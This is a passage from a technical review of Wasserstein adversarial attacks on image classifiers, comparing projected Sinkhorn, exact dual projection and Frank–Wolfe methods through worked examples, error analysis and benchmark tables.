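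Wong and colleagues point out that a different use of duality would solve the projection problem more efficiently when the transport cost is the plain distance between pixels, as in their main experiments. They kept the slower formulation because it also accepts p-Wasserstein distances and other cost matrices.

### A test with a known answer

Wu and colleagues tested the projection without a classifier. They drew two random 20 × 20 images, a and b, and scaled each to a mass of 1. The Wasserstein distance between them was 0.797. They then used projected Sinkhorn with a 5 × 5 window to project b onto balls around a, and measured each result's distance from a with a linear-programming solver.

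The point b is at distance 0.797 from the center of the ball. With radius 0.5, b lies outside the ball, so the correct projection should be on the boundary, at distance 0.5. A ball of radius 1.0 already contains b, so projection should leave it at 0.797.

| γ | Distance at radius 0.5 | Iterations | Distance at radius 1.0 | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.267 | 28 | 0.356 | 21 |
| 1/5,000 | 0.402 | 44 | 0.498 | 111 |
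| 1/10,000 | 0.437 | 205 | 0.555 | 197 |
| 1/20,000 | numerical failure | – | numerical failure | – |
| Correct answer | 0.500 | – | 0.797 | – |

Every result lies too close to a. At γ = 1/1,000, the constant that Wong and colleagues used for MNIST, the method covers little more than half the distance it should at radius 0.5. The error is more striking at radius 1.0, where b should not move at all. The method pulls it more than halfway towards a, and even at γ = 1/10,000 the result is 30% too close. Wu and colleagues' own two algorithms reached 0.500 and 0.797 on the same two problems, so the error comes from the approximation, not the test.

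This example is a single pair of random-noise images, which look nothing like digits or photographs. It shows that the error can be large, but not how large it is in an actual attack.

### The entropy term outweighs the distance

Wu and colleagues explain the error with a uniform image, in which each of the n pixels holds 1/n of the mass. Suppose the gradient step changes nothing, so that w = x. The correct projection is then z = x, at a squared distance of zero. The obvious plan leaves all the mass in place, with n entries of 1/n on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For this plan, Σ Π_ij log Π_ij is −log n, or −6.7 for 784 pixels. This is the highest value any plan for this image can have, so the entropy term gives leaving the mass in place the maximum penalty. Because the distance term is zero, the entropy term dominates the objective unless γ is very small.

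The size of the entropy term is only part of the explanation, since adding a constant to an objective does not change its solution. The solution depends on how much a plan can lower the term by spreading mass over more pixels. Without a window, spreading can lower the sum from −6.7 to −13.3, a further drop of log n. With a 5×5 window, each pixel has at most 25 destinations, so the drop cannot exceed log 25, or 3.2, however large the image is.

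The uniform image also hides the damage. Neighbouring pixels exchange equal amounts of mass, so the plan changes a great deal while the image hardly changes at all, except near its borders. The image itself suffers where bright pixels meet dark ones. Take a bright pixel that holds 1% of the total mass and has one black neighbour, and suppose again that w = x. If the budget allows it, the regularised solution moves an amount t to the neighbour, where t satisfies

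2t = γ log((0.01 − t)/t).

At γ = 1/1,000, t is about 0.00106, so the pixel loses 11% of its brightness even though no change was needed. At γ = 1/10,000, it loses 2%. If the same pixel held all the mass in the image, it would lose only 0.3% at γ = 1/1,000. The squared distance limits changes less as more pixels share the mass, because the numbers being squared are smaller.

This helps explain why larger images need a smaller γ. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the growth of log n, but their experiments used 5×5 windows, which limit the gain from spreading. The shrinking distance term is therefore probably the main reason. For ImageNet, they set γ to 1/100,000 and 1/200,000.

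Spreading also wastes budget, because the constraint limits the cost of the plan that the algorithm finds, which may not be the lowest-cost plan for the same image. For example, two pixels that swap equal amounts of mass use up budget without changing the image. In the toy test with γ = 1/1,000, the image moved a distance of 0.267 at radius 0.5 and 0.356 at radius 1.0. If the plan at radius 0.5 had left some of its budget unused, raising the radius would have changed nothing. That plan must therefore have cost about 0.5, nearly twice the distance that the image moved.

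The same mechanism may explain why the perturbations in the early Wasserstein attacks of Wong and colleagues traced the shapes in the original image. Wong and colleagues took this as a property of the Wasserstein ball, but Wu and colleagues attribute it to heavy regularisation, which makes every pixel spread mass to its neighbours. These flows cancel where brightness is even, but at an edge mass moves from the bright side to the dark side, so the perturbation outlines the object. To support this explanation, Wu and colleagues increased the entropy term in a different attack, based on Frank–Wolfe, and the outlines appeared. With little regularisation, that attack's perturbations moved only a few pixels and showed no outlines.

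### Why a smaller γ does not cure it

Reducing γ brings the projection closer to the correct one. Wong and colleagues knew that too much regularisation does harm, and in an appendix they compared values of γ from 1 down to 1/1,000. At 1 and 1/10, and in almost every case at 1/100, the projection blurred the digits so badly that the attack found no adversarial examples. The team chose values at which the attack worked, but an attack can work even when the projection is inaccurate, as the first row of the toy test suggests.

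Reducing γ further runs into two obstacles, one of which is speed. In the toy test at radius 0.5, reducing γ from 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 raised the iteration count from 28 to 205. In attacks on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues counted 33 iterations per projection at γ = 1/3,000 and 79 at 1/10,000. They note that the exact convergence rate of projected Sinkhorn is unknown, so no formula predicts how many iterations a given γ will need.

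The other obstacle is numerical overflow. The column update contains exp(w_j/γ), and single-precision arithmetic, the usual choice on graphics processors, cannot represent numbers above about e⁸⁸. The brightest pixels in the toy test hold about 0.005 of the mass, so the exponent is about 50 at γ = 1/10,000, which is within the limit, and about 100 at γ = 1/20,000, where the method failed. Overflow starts at a larger γ in a real attack, because the gradient step can raise w_j well above any original pixel value. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues got no usable results at γ = 1/2,000, half the value Wong and colleagues had chosen.

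Better programming could probably remove the overflow. If t = W(a), then t + log t = log a, so the column update can find t from

t + log t = w_j/γ + log(s_j/γ)

without ever computing the huge exponential. Software for ordinary optimal transport already works with logarithms in this way. PythonOT's *Source code for ot.bregman*, part of a widely used library, recommends a logarithmic version of Sinkhorn iteration on graphics processors because it avoids numerical problems. It also describes starting with a large regularisation and reducing it in stages, which sometimes leads to better solutions. This advice concerns transport between two given images, and projection adds a moving target and a price to the calculation. Logarithms would also do nothing about the growing number of iterations, or about the error that remains at any γ above zero.

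### Inside the ball, but far from its edge

Wong and colleagues stress that the approximation affects only which point of the ball the method selects. The regularised problem has the same constraints as the exact one, so its solution always lies within radius ε of the original image. An adversarial example found this way is therefore genuine, as long as the attack does not afterwards clip pixel values, which can push an image out of the ball.

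However, the guarantee applies to the solution of the regularised problem, which the algorithm only approaches. In the two-pixel example, the image after one iteration had too much mass and its plan used two and a half times the budget. The code that Wong and colleagues released stops after 50 iterations by default, far fewer than the 205 in the toy test. It can also stop earlier, when the dual objective has almost stopped changing, but that rule does not check the constraints directly. Hu and colleagues added a check that accepts a projection only if the plan exceeds the budget by no more than 1% and the total mass is within 1% of the correct value.

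In practice, the inward pull leaves much of the budget unused. Wu and colleagues attacked the first 100 MNIST test digits at radius 0.5 and measured the resulting distances with a linear-programming solver. With projected Sinkhorn at γ = 1/1,000, every image was inside the ball and the average distance was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for exact projection. Neither figure includes a correction for pixels brighter than 1. Hu and colleagues also found that images from the original attack often used less than half of their budget.

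These distances come from complete attacks, so they also depend on the size of the gradient steps, which must be large for the attack to make progress against the inward pull. They still limit what a failed attack can show about robustness. If projected Sinkhorn finds no adversarial example at a radius of 0.5, it may have searched mostly within a distance of 0.1 or 0.2, and the classifier may still misclassify many images farther out.

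## Exact projection by searching over transport plans

Wu and colleagues' algorithm changes the transport plan directly and derives the adversarial image from it. This avoids solving a linear program just to check whether an image is within budget.

### From images to plans

The attacker wants an image z that maximises ℓ(z, y) subject to W(x, z) ≤ δ, with the budget δ = εM as before. Any plan Π that starts from x determines an image, because the mass arriving at pixel j is the column sum z_j = Σ_i Π_ij. Wu and colleagues substitute these column sums into the loss and solve

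maximise ℓ(z, y) with z_j = Σ_i Π_ij, over all Π ≥ 0,

subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i for every i, and Σ Π_ij C_ij ≤ δ.

The two problems have the same maximum because they allow the same images. An image's Wasserstein distance from the original is the lowest transport cost of any plan that produces it, so the image is in the ball exactly when at least one such plan is within the budget. Neither problem caps pixel values at 1, and Wu and colleagues handle that limit separately.

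Searching over transport plans removes the old formulation's column constraints, one per pixel, which tied the plan to an unknown image. Two kinds of linear constraint remain. Each row of the plan must consist of non-negative numbers that add up to x_i, and the plan's total transport cost must be at most δ. Checking both takes only addition and multiplication.

The gradient also carries over easily. Since z_j is a plain sum, the derivative of the loss with respect to Π_ij equals its derivative with respect to z_j. An extra unit of brightness at pixel j has the same effect on the loss wherever it came from, so every row of the plan's gradient is a copy of the image's gradient. Ordinary backpropagation through the classifier computes that gradient once, and the attack then takes a step of size η:

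G_ij = Π_ij + η ∂ℓ/∂z_j.

The table G usually breaks the constraints, so the attack must project it back onto the set of allowed plans.

The reformulation raises the number of unknowns from n to n², though local transport plans cut this to k² per pixel. Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, used a more compact change of variable that records only the flow between neighbouring pixels, which takes 1,512 numbers for an MNIST digit.

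### A different projection

Projecting a plan means finding the allowed table nearest to G:

minimise ½ Σ (Π_ij − G_ij)² subject to the row and budget constraints.

Projecting a transport plan differs from finding the allowed image nearest to a given image. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each hold half the mass, the initial plan moves none of it, and the budget is 0.3. A gradient step subtracts 0.1 from the first column of the plan and adds 0.1 to the second, which gives the rows (0.4, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.6). The column sums give the image (0.3, 0.7), which is at distance 0.2 from the original, so image projection would leave it unchanged. Plan projection has to remove the negative entry, because the amount of mass moved from pixel 2 to pixel 1 cannot be negative. The second row becomes (0, 0.5), and the resulting image is (0.4, 0.6).

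The word "exact" therefore refers to the projection of the plan. Finding the nearest image is a separate problem. *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, 2020), a master's thesis that extends the paper, solves it by running the whole method with the squared distance between images in place of the classifier's loss. Each run takes many gradient steps, each followed by a plan projection. The exact method found the correct distances this way in the test that exposed projected Sinkhorn's error.

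### Dykstra's alternating projections

Wu and colleagues first tried projecting onto the two kinds of constraint in turn. Each projection is easy on its own. Projection onto the row constraints treats every row separately. The budget constraint defines a half-space (all points on one side of a flat boundary), and projection onto it has a closed formula. If the plan's cost exceeds the budget by e, the formula subtracts e·C_ij / Σ C² from each entry (i, j), where Σ C² is the sum of all squared costs.

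Alternating between the two projections leads to a plan that satisfies both constraints, but not necessarily to the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm corrects this by storing the change that the last projection onto each set made to the plan, and subtracting it before projecting onto that set again. The plans then converge to the true projection.

Alternating between the two projections can converge slowly, because each partly undoes the other. For example, the row (0.2, 0.8) might have to sum to 1 under a budget that limits the second entry to 0.3. The half-space step cuts the row to (0.2, 0.3). The row step then restores the missing 0.5 by adding 0.25 to each entry, which gives (0.45, 0.55). The second entry now exceeds its limit by 0.25 instead of 0.5, and each further round halves the excess again.

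The method converges more slowly on larger plans. If every row spreads mass over all 25 pixels of a 5×5 window, then by the same calculation about 88% of the excess remains after each round, so reducing it a thousandfold takes more than 50 rounds. Entries that should be zero slow the method further, because the half-space step applies part of its correction to them and the row step then undoes that part.

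Wu tested the algorithm on a random plan for a 10 × 10 image. It needed a few hundred iterations before the error began to shrink at a steady but slow rate. The running time is also unpredictable. *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm* (Vestini and Kempf, 2025) explains that for sets with flat faces the error eventually shrinks geometrically, but the constants needed to bound it depend on the starting point in a way nobody can compute beforehand. The algorithm can also stall, repeating the same points while only its stored corrections change. *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues, 2020) proves that a stall can last arbitrarily long.

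Vestini and Kempf found that once Dykstra's algorithm stalls, a formula gives the remaining length of the stall, so the algorithm can jump to the end of it in one update. In their example with a square and a line, this skipped 14 cycles. However, the jump does not speed up the slow geometric phase, so it would not by itself make the algorithm practical inside an attack.

### A single price for transport

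Dual projection, the method Wu and colleagues adopted, keeps the row constraints and replaces the budget with a transport price λ. For a fixed price, it solves

g(λ) = min ½ Σ (Π_ij − G_ij)² + λ(Σ Π_ij C_ij − δ),

where the minimum is over all non-negative plans with the correct row sums. Completing the square turns the part that depends on Π into

½ Σ (Π_ij − (G_ij − λC_ij))².

For a fixed λ, the best plan is thus the projection of G − λC onto the row constraints. Subtracting λC lowers each entry in proportion to the distance its mass would travel, so entries on the diagonal, where mass stays put, keep their value. No constraint links the rows any more, so each row can be solved separately using the same λ.

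The remaining task is to find the price that maximises g. Its derivative at λ is the cost of the best plan minus the budget:

g′(λ) = Σ Π_ij C_ij − δ.

Raising the multiplier λ on transport cost never increases the cost of the best plan. Let Π and Π′ be the best plans at multipliers λ < λ′, with transport costs c and c′. Each plan does at least as well as the other at its own multiplier. Adding the two inequalities cancels the squared distances and leaves (λ′ − λ)(c′ − c) ≤ 0, so c′ ≤ c. If the plan's transport cost exceeds the budget, the correct multiplier is higher, and if it is below the budget, the correct multiplier is lower or zero.

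With the right Lagrange multiplier for the Wasserstein budget, the plan is the exact projection of G. This projection is unique because the squared distance is strictly convex. The search is over the multiplier alone and, unlike projected Sinkhorn, needs no entropy term.

### Projecting one row

The set of non-negative numbers with a fixed total is called a simplex. Let v be row i of G − λC. Its projection onto the simplex with total x_i comes from a short routine:

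1. Sort the entries from largest to smallest, u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ …
2. Find the largest j for which u_j + (x_i − u₁ − … − u_j)/j is positive, and call it ρ.
3. Compute the shift s = (x_i − u₁ − … − u_ρ)/ρ, add s to every entry of v, and replace negative results with 0.

*Projection onto the probability simplex* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) gives a short proof of the routine and a geometric picture of it. In the picture, the entries of v are points on a number line, which all slide by the same amount until the points to the right of zero add up to the required total. Sliding preserves the order, so the positive entries of the answer always correspond to the largest entries of v. The routine therefore only has to find how many there are, which it does in its second step.

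For example, the row (0.2, −1.2) with total 1 passes the test at j = 1, where the value is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and fails at j = 2, where it is −1.2 + 1 = −0.2. So ρ = 1, the shift is 0.8, and the projected row is (1, 0).

Most of the computation is sorting. A full plan has n rows of n entries, so testing one value of the Lagrange multiplier takes on the order of n² log n operations. Restricting transport to a k×k window leaves k² entries per row and reduces this to n·k² log k. For an MNIST digit and a 5×5 window, each test sorts 784 lists of 25 numbers.

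A graphics processor can sort many rows at once. Wu and colleagues store a local plan as a compact table with k² columns instead of a sparse n × n table. Column sums are harder to compute in this layout, but the search for the Lagrange multiplier does not use them. In their timings on one type of processor, an iteration of dual projection ran five to seven times faster than one of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about twice as fast on ImageNet. On another type, projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster per iteration on ImageNet.

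### Halving the interval

The search needs an interval that contains the right price. Zero is the lower end, and Wu and colleagues proved that the price cannot exceed

u = (2 max |G_ij| + max x_i) / min C_ij,

where the minimum is over pairs of different pixels. Above this value, the diagonal entry of each row of G − λC exceeds every other entry by more than x_i. A simplex projection then gives the whole total to the largest entry, so all the mass stays in place. The plan costs nothing, which is below the budget, so the price must be too high.

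The algorithm tries the midpoint of the interval. If the resulting plan's transport cost exceeds δ, the midpoint becomes the new lower end. Otherwise, it becomes the new upper end.

The two-pixel case shows the whole procedure. Pixel 1 holds all the mass, so x = (1, 0). The transport cost between the pixels is 1 per unit of mass, and the budget is 0.3. The gradient step has changed the first row to (0.2, 0.8), and no entry of G exceeds 0.8 in absolute value. Pixel 2 has no mass, so its row is zero for every value of the multiplier. The upper bound on the multiplier is 2 × 0.8 + 1 = 2.6.

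At price λ, the first row of G − λC is (0.2, 0.8 − λ). It falls short of the total of 1 by λ, so the simplex projection adds λ/2 to each entry and gives

(0.2 + λ/2, 0.8 − λ/2).

This holds up to λ = 1.6, beyond which the row stays at (1, 0). The second entry is the cost of the plan. Setting it to 0.3 gives λ = 1 and the row (0.7, 0.3), which is also the adversarial image. Halving finds the same answer without using the formula:

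| Interval | Price tried | Projected row | Cost against 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.6 | 1.3 | (0.850, 0.150) | below |
| 0 to 1.3 | 0.65 | (0.525, 0.475) | above |
| 0.65 to 1.3 | 0.975 | (0.688, 0.313) | above |
| 0.975 to 1.3 | 1.138 | (0.769, 0.231) | below |
| 0.975 to 1.138 | 1.056 | (0.728, 0.272) | below |

Wu and colleagues stop the search when the interval is no wider than 10⁻⁴ or the transport cost is within 10⁻⁴ of the budget. In this example, the cost meets the second condition at the 13th multiplier, 1.00007. In their attacks, the search typically took 15 halvings. They divide each gradient by its largest absolute entry before taking a step, which usually keeps the upper bound between 2 and 3, and 15 halvings shrink an interval of that width to less than 10⁻⁴.

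When the search ends, the optimal Lagrange multiplier lies between the two ends of the interval. The lower end may give a plan whose transport cost slightly exceeds the budget, so Wu and colleagues recommend computing the final plan from the upper end, which always gives a plan within the budget. This may leave a little of the budget unused, but it guarantees that the image lies within the Wasserstein radius.

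*Fast projection onto the intersection of simplex and singly linear constraint* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) gives a faster search for the single-row version of this projection, which also arises in robust optimisation. The search first tries a price of zero and stops if the result is already within the limit. Otherwise it uses a secant method, which draws a straight line through the costs at two prices to estimate where the cost meets the limit. In the paper's experiments, it beat both a Newton-type method and the commercial solver Gurobi. The secant method should also work for transport plans, since the total cost is a sum over rows and still never rises with the price. The gain would be modest, though, because the halving search takes only about 15 steps.

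### What exact projection guarantees

With exact projection, each step of the attack ends at the allowed plan nearest to G, up to the small numerical tolerance. If only local plans are considered, it ends at the nearest allowed local plan. The guarantee for the whole attack is weaker and depends on the loss. If the loss is concave in the image, it is also concave in the plan, because the image is given by the plan's column sums, which are linear. Projected gradient descent then converges to the global maximum. A neural network's loss is generally not concave, so the attack converges only to a stationary point, where no small allowed change raises the loss to first order.

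Searching over plans does not add false stopping points of its own. To first order, the effect of a change in the plan depends only on the change in its column sums:

Σ_ij ΔΠ_ij ∂ℓ/∂z_j = Σ_j Δz_j ∂ℓ/∂z_j.

Every image in the ball has an allowed plan, so if an allowed change to the image would raise the loss to first order, some allowed change to the plan would too. A plan is therefore stationary exactly when its image is. An attack that searches over plans can still take different steps from one that projects images exactly, so the two may end at different stationary points from the same starting image.

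## Frank–Wolfe attacks, which need no projection

A gradient step can leave the set of allowed transport plans, so dual projection then has to find the nearest allowed plan. The Frank–Wolfe method needs no projection because its steps stay within the set. Marguerite Straus-Frank and Philip Wolfe published the method in 1956. Pokutta (2023) writes in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm* that it drew limited attention until about 2013, when machine learning produced large problems with complicated constraints. Chen, Zhou and colleagues applied a variant of it to attacks on classifiers in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018), and *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) used it for perturbations with a prescribed structure. Wu and colleagues applied it to transport plans.

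### Following the gradient and mixing

Let H_ij = −∂ℓ/∂z_j, so that H_ij is low where extra brightness at pixel j would raise the loss. At step t, counted from 1, the attack does two things:

1. It finds the allowed plan Π̂ that minimises Σ Π̂_ij H_ij.
2. It replaces the current plan Π with (1 − η)Π + ηΠ̂, where η = 2/(t + 1).

If the loss were linear, Π̂ would be the best plan. A network's loss is close to linear only near the current plan, and Π̂ may be far away, so the attack usually moves only part of the distance. The fraction it moves is 1 at the first step, which replaces the starting plan entirely, then 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on. After T steps, the plan is a weighted average of all T solutions, in which the k-th has weight 2k/(T(T + 1)). After ten steps, the latest solution has a weight of 18% and the first has less than 2%.

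The mixture always satisfies the constraints. Its entries are non-negative because those of both plans are. Row i sums to (1 − η)x_i + ηx_i = x_i. If the two plans have transport costs c and ĉ, neither above δ, the mixture has transport cost (1 − η)c + ηĉ, which is also at most δ. The same holds for any convex set, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members.

The linear problem also provides a stopping test, the Frank–Wolfe gap Σ (Π_ij − Π̂_ij)H_ij. The gap estimates how much the loss could still rise, and it is zero exactly when the current plan is stationary. If the loss is concave, the distance from the maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which *Complexity of Linear Minimization and Projection on Some Sets* (2021) describes as the best possible rate in general. Chen and colleagues proved a slower rate of 1/√T for their attack.

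Averaging transport plans can leave some of the budget unused. If one plan moves mass from pixel A to pixel B and a later one moves mass from B to A, both movements count towards the mixture's transport cost but cancel in the image. This may be why Wu and colleagues, attacking 100 MNIST digits at radius 0.5, measured an average distance of 0.43 with Frank–Wolfe and 0.49 with dual projection, before correcting pixels brighter than 1. With a fixed budget, an attack that stays away from the boundary of the allowed set has fewer perturbations to choose from, although Chen and colleagues had criticised PGD for producing examples close to the boundary because this makes the distortion large.

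### The dual of the linear problem

Finding Π̂ means solving a linear program:

minimise Σ Π_ij H_ij over all Π ≥ 0,

subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i for every i, and Σ Π_ij C_ij ≤ δ.

Standard solvers are too slow for plans of this size, so Wu and colleagues first tried the approach that works for projection. They replaced the budget with a transport price λ, which gives the objective

Σ Π_ij (H_ij + λC_ij) − λδ.

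The rows no longer affect one another. The best choice for row i is to send all its mass to the pixel j with the smallest H_ij + λC_ij, so the dual problem is to

maximise −λδ + Σ_i x_i min_j (H_ij + λC_ij) over all λ ≥ 0.

The optimal dual variable is at most 2 max |H_ij| / min C_ij, where the minimum is over pairs of different pixels, because above this value all the mass stays in place. The dual function is concave and piecewise linear, so bisection can find its maximum.

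Recovering the transport plan from the budget's multiplier is harder. In dual projection, the squared distance makes the best plan unique for every multiplier. In the Frank–Wolfe step, each pixel sends all its mass to one destination, and the plan jumps when the multiplier passes a value at which two destinations tie. The plan just below that value may exceed the budget while the plan just above it leaves some of the budget unused. An optimal plan must then split a pixel's mass between tied destinations, in proportions that the multiplier doesn't determine.

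Wu and colleagues show the failure with a two-pixel example. Pixel 1 holds all the mass, so x = (1, 0). Moving a unit of mass between the pixels costs 1, the budget is 0.5, and the first row of H is (1, −1). A plan that keeps α at pixel 1 and moves 1 − α has an objective value of α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. The attacker minimizes this value, and the budget requires α ≥ 0.5, so the best plan moves half the mass.

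The dual function is −0.5λ + min(1, λ − 1). It rises until λ = 2 and falls afterwards, so the right price is 2. At that price the first row of H + λC is (1, 1), and every split of the mass is equally good:

| Share kept, α | Transport cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | allowed, but moves nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | the correct plan |
| 0 | 1 | twice the budget |

If a rounding error makes the computed row (1 + ξ, 1 − ξ) for some tiny positive ξ, the tie disappears and the unique minimiser moves all the mass. The resulting image lies outside the Wasserstein ball, so it is not a valid adversarial example.

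When the multiplier on the budget constraint is positive, an optimal plan must also use the whole budget, and this condition identifies the correct plan in this example. Wu and colleagues point out that for a full image, using this condition can require solving a system of linear equations for some of the plan's entries, which is poorly suited to graphics processors and still sensitive to rounding.

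A simpler remedy would be to mix plans. The halving search ends with two multipliers, one whose plan exceeds the budget and one whose plan does not, and some mixture of the two plans uses exactly δ. In the example, one plan moves everything and the other moves nothing, so an even mixture gives the right answer. In general, the mixture's objective exceeds the minimum by at most δ times the width of the search's final interval.

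### The repair by entropic regularisation

Wu and colleagues instead added an entropy term and solved

minimise Σ Π_ij H_ij + γ Σ Π_ij log Π_ij

under the same constraints. For a fixed price, setting the derivatives to zero and scaling each row to its required total gives

Π_ij = x_i exp(−(H_ij + λC_ij)/γ) / Σ_k exp(−(H_ik + λC_ik)/γ).

This is a softmin, a smooth version of choosing the minimum. Most of the mass goes to the destination where the gradient entry plus the multiplier times the distance is smallest, and destinations that tie receive equal shares. As γ approaches zero, the shares of destinations that don't attain the minimum vanish.

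The best plan is now unique at every price, and its transport cost changes smoothly with λ, so the halving search can compare it with δ as before. In the two-pixel example, the share of mass that moves is

1 / (1 + exp((λ − 2)/γ)),

which equals 0.5 at λ = 2 for any γ. With γ = 0.001, an error of ξ = 10⁻⁷ changes the share at that price from 0.5 to 0.50005, whereas without the entropy term it would change to 1.

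The search usually takes 15 halvings, as in dual projection, but each halving needs no sorting and runs two to three times faster. Wu and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the dual function to choose the next value of the dual variable, but it failed to converge in some cases. For small γ, the smoothed function is still close to piecewise linear, so a Newton step can easily overshoot.

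Wong and colleagues had already derived the regularised linear problem in an appendix on provable defences. Their algorithm for it, which they called "conjugate Sinkhorn iteration", keeps projected Sinkhorn's updates for the row variable and the budget multiplier but fixes the column variable in advance.

### Why entropy does less harm here

Projected Sinkhorn and this Frank–Wolfe attack use the same entropy term, but they add it to different objectives. Projected Sinkhorn adds it to a squared distance, which can be close to zero, so the entropy term easily dominates. The Frank–Wolfe attack adds it to a linear objective that grows in proportion to mass. To see the effect, write Π_ij = x_i p_ij, where p_ij is the share of pixel i's mass that goes to pixel j. Apart from a constant, row i then contributes

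x_i (Σ_j p_ij H_ij + γ Σ_j p_ij log p_ij).

The mass x_i multiplies both terms, so it does not affect the best shares for a given value of the dual variable. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues could use γ = 0.001 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet alike, while projected Sinkhorn needed a much smaller γ on larger images. The size of the gradient still matters, so they divide H by its largest absolute entry at each step.

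A smaller γ slows projected Sinkhorn and makes it overflow. The Frank–Wolfe attack avoids both problems because the number of halvings hardly depends on γ, and subtracting the smallest entry of each row before taking exponentials prevents overflow.

*An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (Weed, 2018) proves that, for linear problems, the error falls exponentially as 1/γ grows, once γ is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the difference in objective value between the best corner of the allowed set and the next best. Many pixels in an image may have nearly equal gradients, which would make this difference tiny and the exponential guarantee of little use.

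A simpler bound in the same paper, which does not depend on that difference, limits the error to γ times the range of the entropy over the allowed set. At a radius of 0.005, at most 0.5% of the mass can leave its pixel, so with a 5×5 window the range is below 0.05 per unit of mass. At γ = 0.001, the error is therefore below 0.00005 per unit. If gradient entries lie between −1 and 1, the attack can gain at most 0.01 per unit at this radius, so the error is at most about 0.5% of the largest possible gain. It could be a larger share of the actual gain, since few pixels have gradients near the extremes.

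In the test on two random images, Frank–Wolfe reached the correct distances with γ = 0.001, the value at which projected Sinkhorn fell furthest short of them.

### What Wasserstein perturbations look like

Wong and colleagues regarded the image outlines in their perturbations as a property of the Wasserstein ball, but Wu and colleagues attributed them to heavy regularisation. The Frank–Wolfe attack can test the cause because it lets the regularisation strength γ vary while the classifier, image and radius stay the same. At γ = 0.001, the perturbations changed only a few pixels. The outlines appeared as Wu and colleagues raised γ in stages, up to 10 in their MNIST and CIFAR-10 examples. Strong regularisation also produced outlines in ImageNet photographs.

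The softmin formula explains both patterns. When γ is tiny, mass moves from pixel i to pixel j only if the drop in H per pixel of distance, (H_ii − H_ij)/C_ij, is at least about λ. A small budget requires a large λ, so few moves meet this threshold. At γ = 10, the scaled gradient has almost no influence. Its entries lie between −1 and 1, so a pixel sends at most 22% more mass to one destination than to another at the same distance. Each pixel therefore spreads its mass almost evenly in all directions, which blurs the image faintly.

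Consider a row of six pixels with an edge in the middle, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), in which every pixel sends a tenth of its brightness to each neighbour. The result is

(0.8, 0.8, 0.74, 0.26, 0.2, 0.2).

Within each flat part, neighbours exchange equal amounts, so nothing changes. At the edge, the bright pixel sends 0.08 and receives only 0.02, so the perturbation darkens that pixel and brightens its neighbour across the boundary. An even slope in brightness would also stay unchanged inside, because each pixel there would gain as much from its brighter neighbour as it lost to its darker one. The perturbation therefore shows up at edges and other abrupt changes in brightness.

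Spreading mass evenly also wastes most of the budget here, because the plan has a transport cost of 0.5 but the new row is at a Wasserstein distance of only 0.06 from the original.

The outlines thus come from strong regularisation and are not a general property of Wasserstein attacks. The evidence consists of example pictures, with no numerical measure of how closely perturbations follow shapes, but the change in γ and the calculation above point to the same cause. The pictures of projected Sinkhorn are less clear-cut. To bring out its approximation error, Wu and colleagues ran it for 1,000 iterations with a smaller step size than in their main tests. With the larger step size, its perturbations were often blurry, without clear outlines, though still much denser than those of the more accurate attacks.

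Even with an exact solver, a small budget confines changes in an image of a digit to the area near its strokes, because the black background has no mass to move. Photographs have mass almost everywhere, so this restriction hardly applies to them.

### Variants of Frank–Wolfe

These attacks use the basic form of Frank–Wolfe. Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro (2021), in *Frank-Wolfe and friends*, explain that it converges slowly when the solution lies on the boundary of the allowed set, and that this led to several variants. The best known adds away steps, which reduce the weight of a poor earlier solution instead of only adding new ones. Pairwise steps transfer weight from the worst earlier solution to the new one. Another variant uses momentum, replacing the current gradient with a running average of recent gradients.

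*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares some of these variants in attacks with full access to the model. The models are logistic regression on MNIST and, on CIFAR-10, a convolutional ResNet-56 with 0.86 million parameters and a Vision Transformer with 86 million. The accuracy tables cover ℓ1 budgets, which limit the sum of all absolute pixel changes. With such a budget, the solution to the linear problem is to put the whole budget on the one value with the largest gradient.

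The table gives the percentage of test images still classified correctly after one step at a budget of 0.5 on MNIST and after ten steps at 64/255 (about 0.25) on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are for ResNet-56.

| Attack | Logistic regression | ResNet-56 | Values changed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.68 | 94.37 | – | – |
| PGD | 92.64 | 94.19 | 2,957 | 1.30 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 87.22 | 92.08 | 2.8 | 0.013 |
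| With momentum | 87.22 | 92.13 | 2.0 | 0.013 |
| With away steps | 90.23 | 92.10 | 2.8 | 3.89 |

Basic Frank–Wolfe did at least as well as the variants here. Korotkova and Katrutsa suggest that the variants may be less effective because their perturbations are too sparse. This could explain the results for momentum, but on ResNet-56 the variant with away steps changed as many values as the basic method and lowered accuracy almost as much.

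The transformer results give little evidence about which method is best. After five steps at 64/255, accuracy was 97.21% with Frank–Wolfe, 97.23% with momentum and 97.28% with PGD, the same as without an attack. The published accuracy after ten steps of Frank–Wolfe is much lower, at 92.08%. However, all four accuracies and the number of changed values in that row are identical to those for ResNet-56, so the row is probably a copying error.

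On ResNet-56, a single step took 0.162 seconds with PGD and 0.0013 with Frank–Wolfe, a hundredfold difference. The fast gradient sign method took 0.154 seconds per step even though it needs no costly projection, so most of the difference must come from something other than the projection, probably the implementation. On the transformer, five steps took 2.09 seconds with PGD and 1.94 with Frank–Wolfe. The away-step times were measured by processing one image at a time, because the method is hard to run in batches.

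Momentum would be easy to add to a Wasserstein attack, since it only changes H before the attack solves the linear problem. The ℓ1 results give little reason to expect a large gain, but neither those results nor Wu and colleagues' experiments cover momentum on transport plans.

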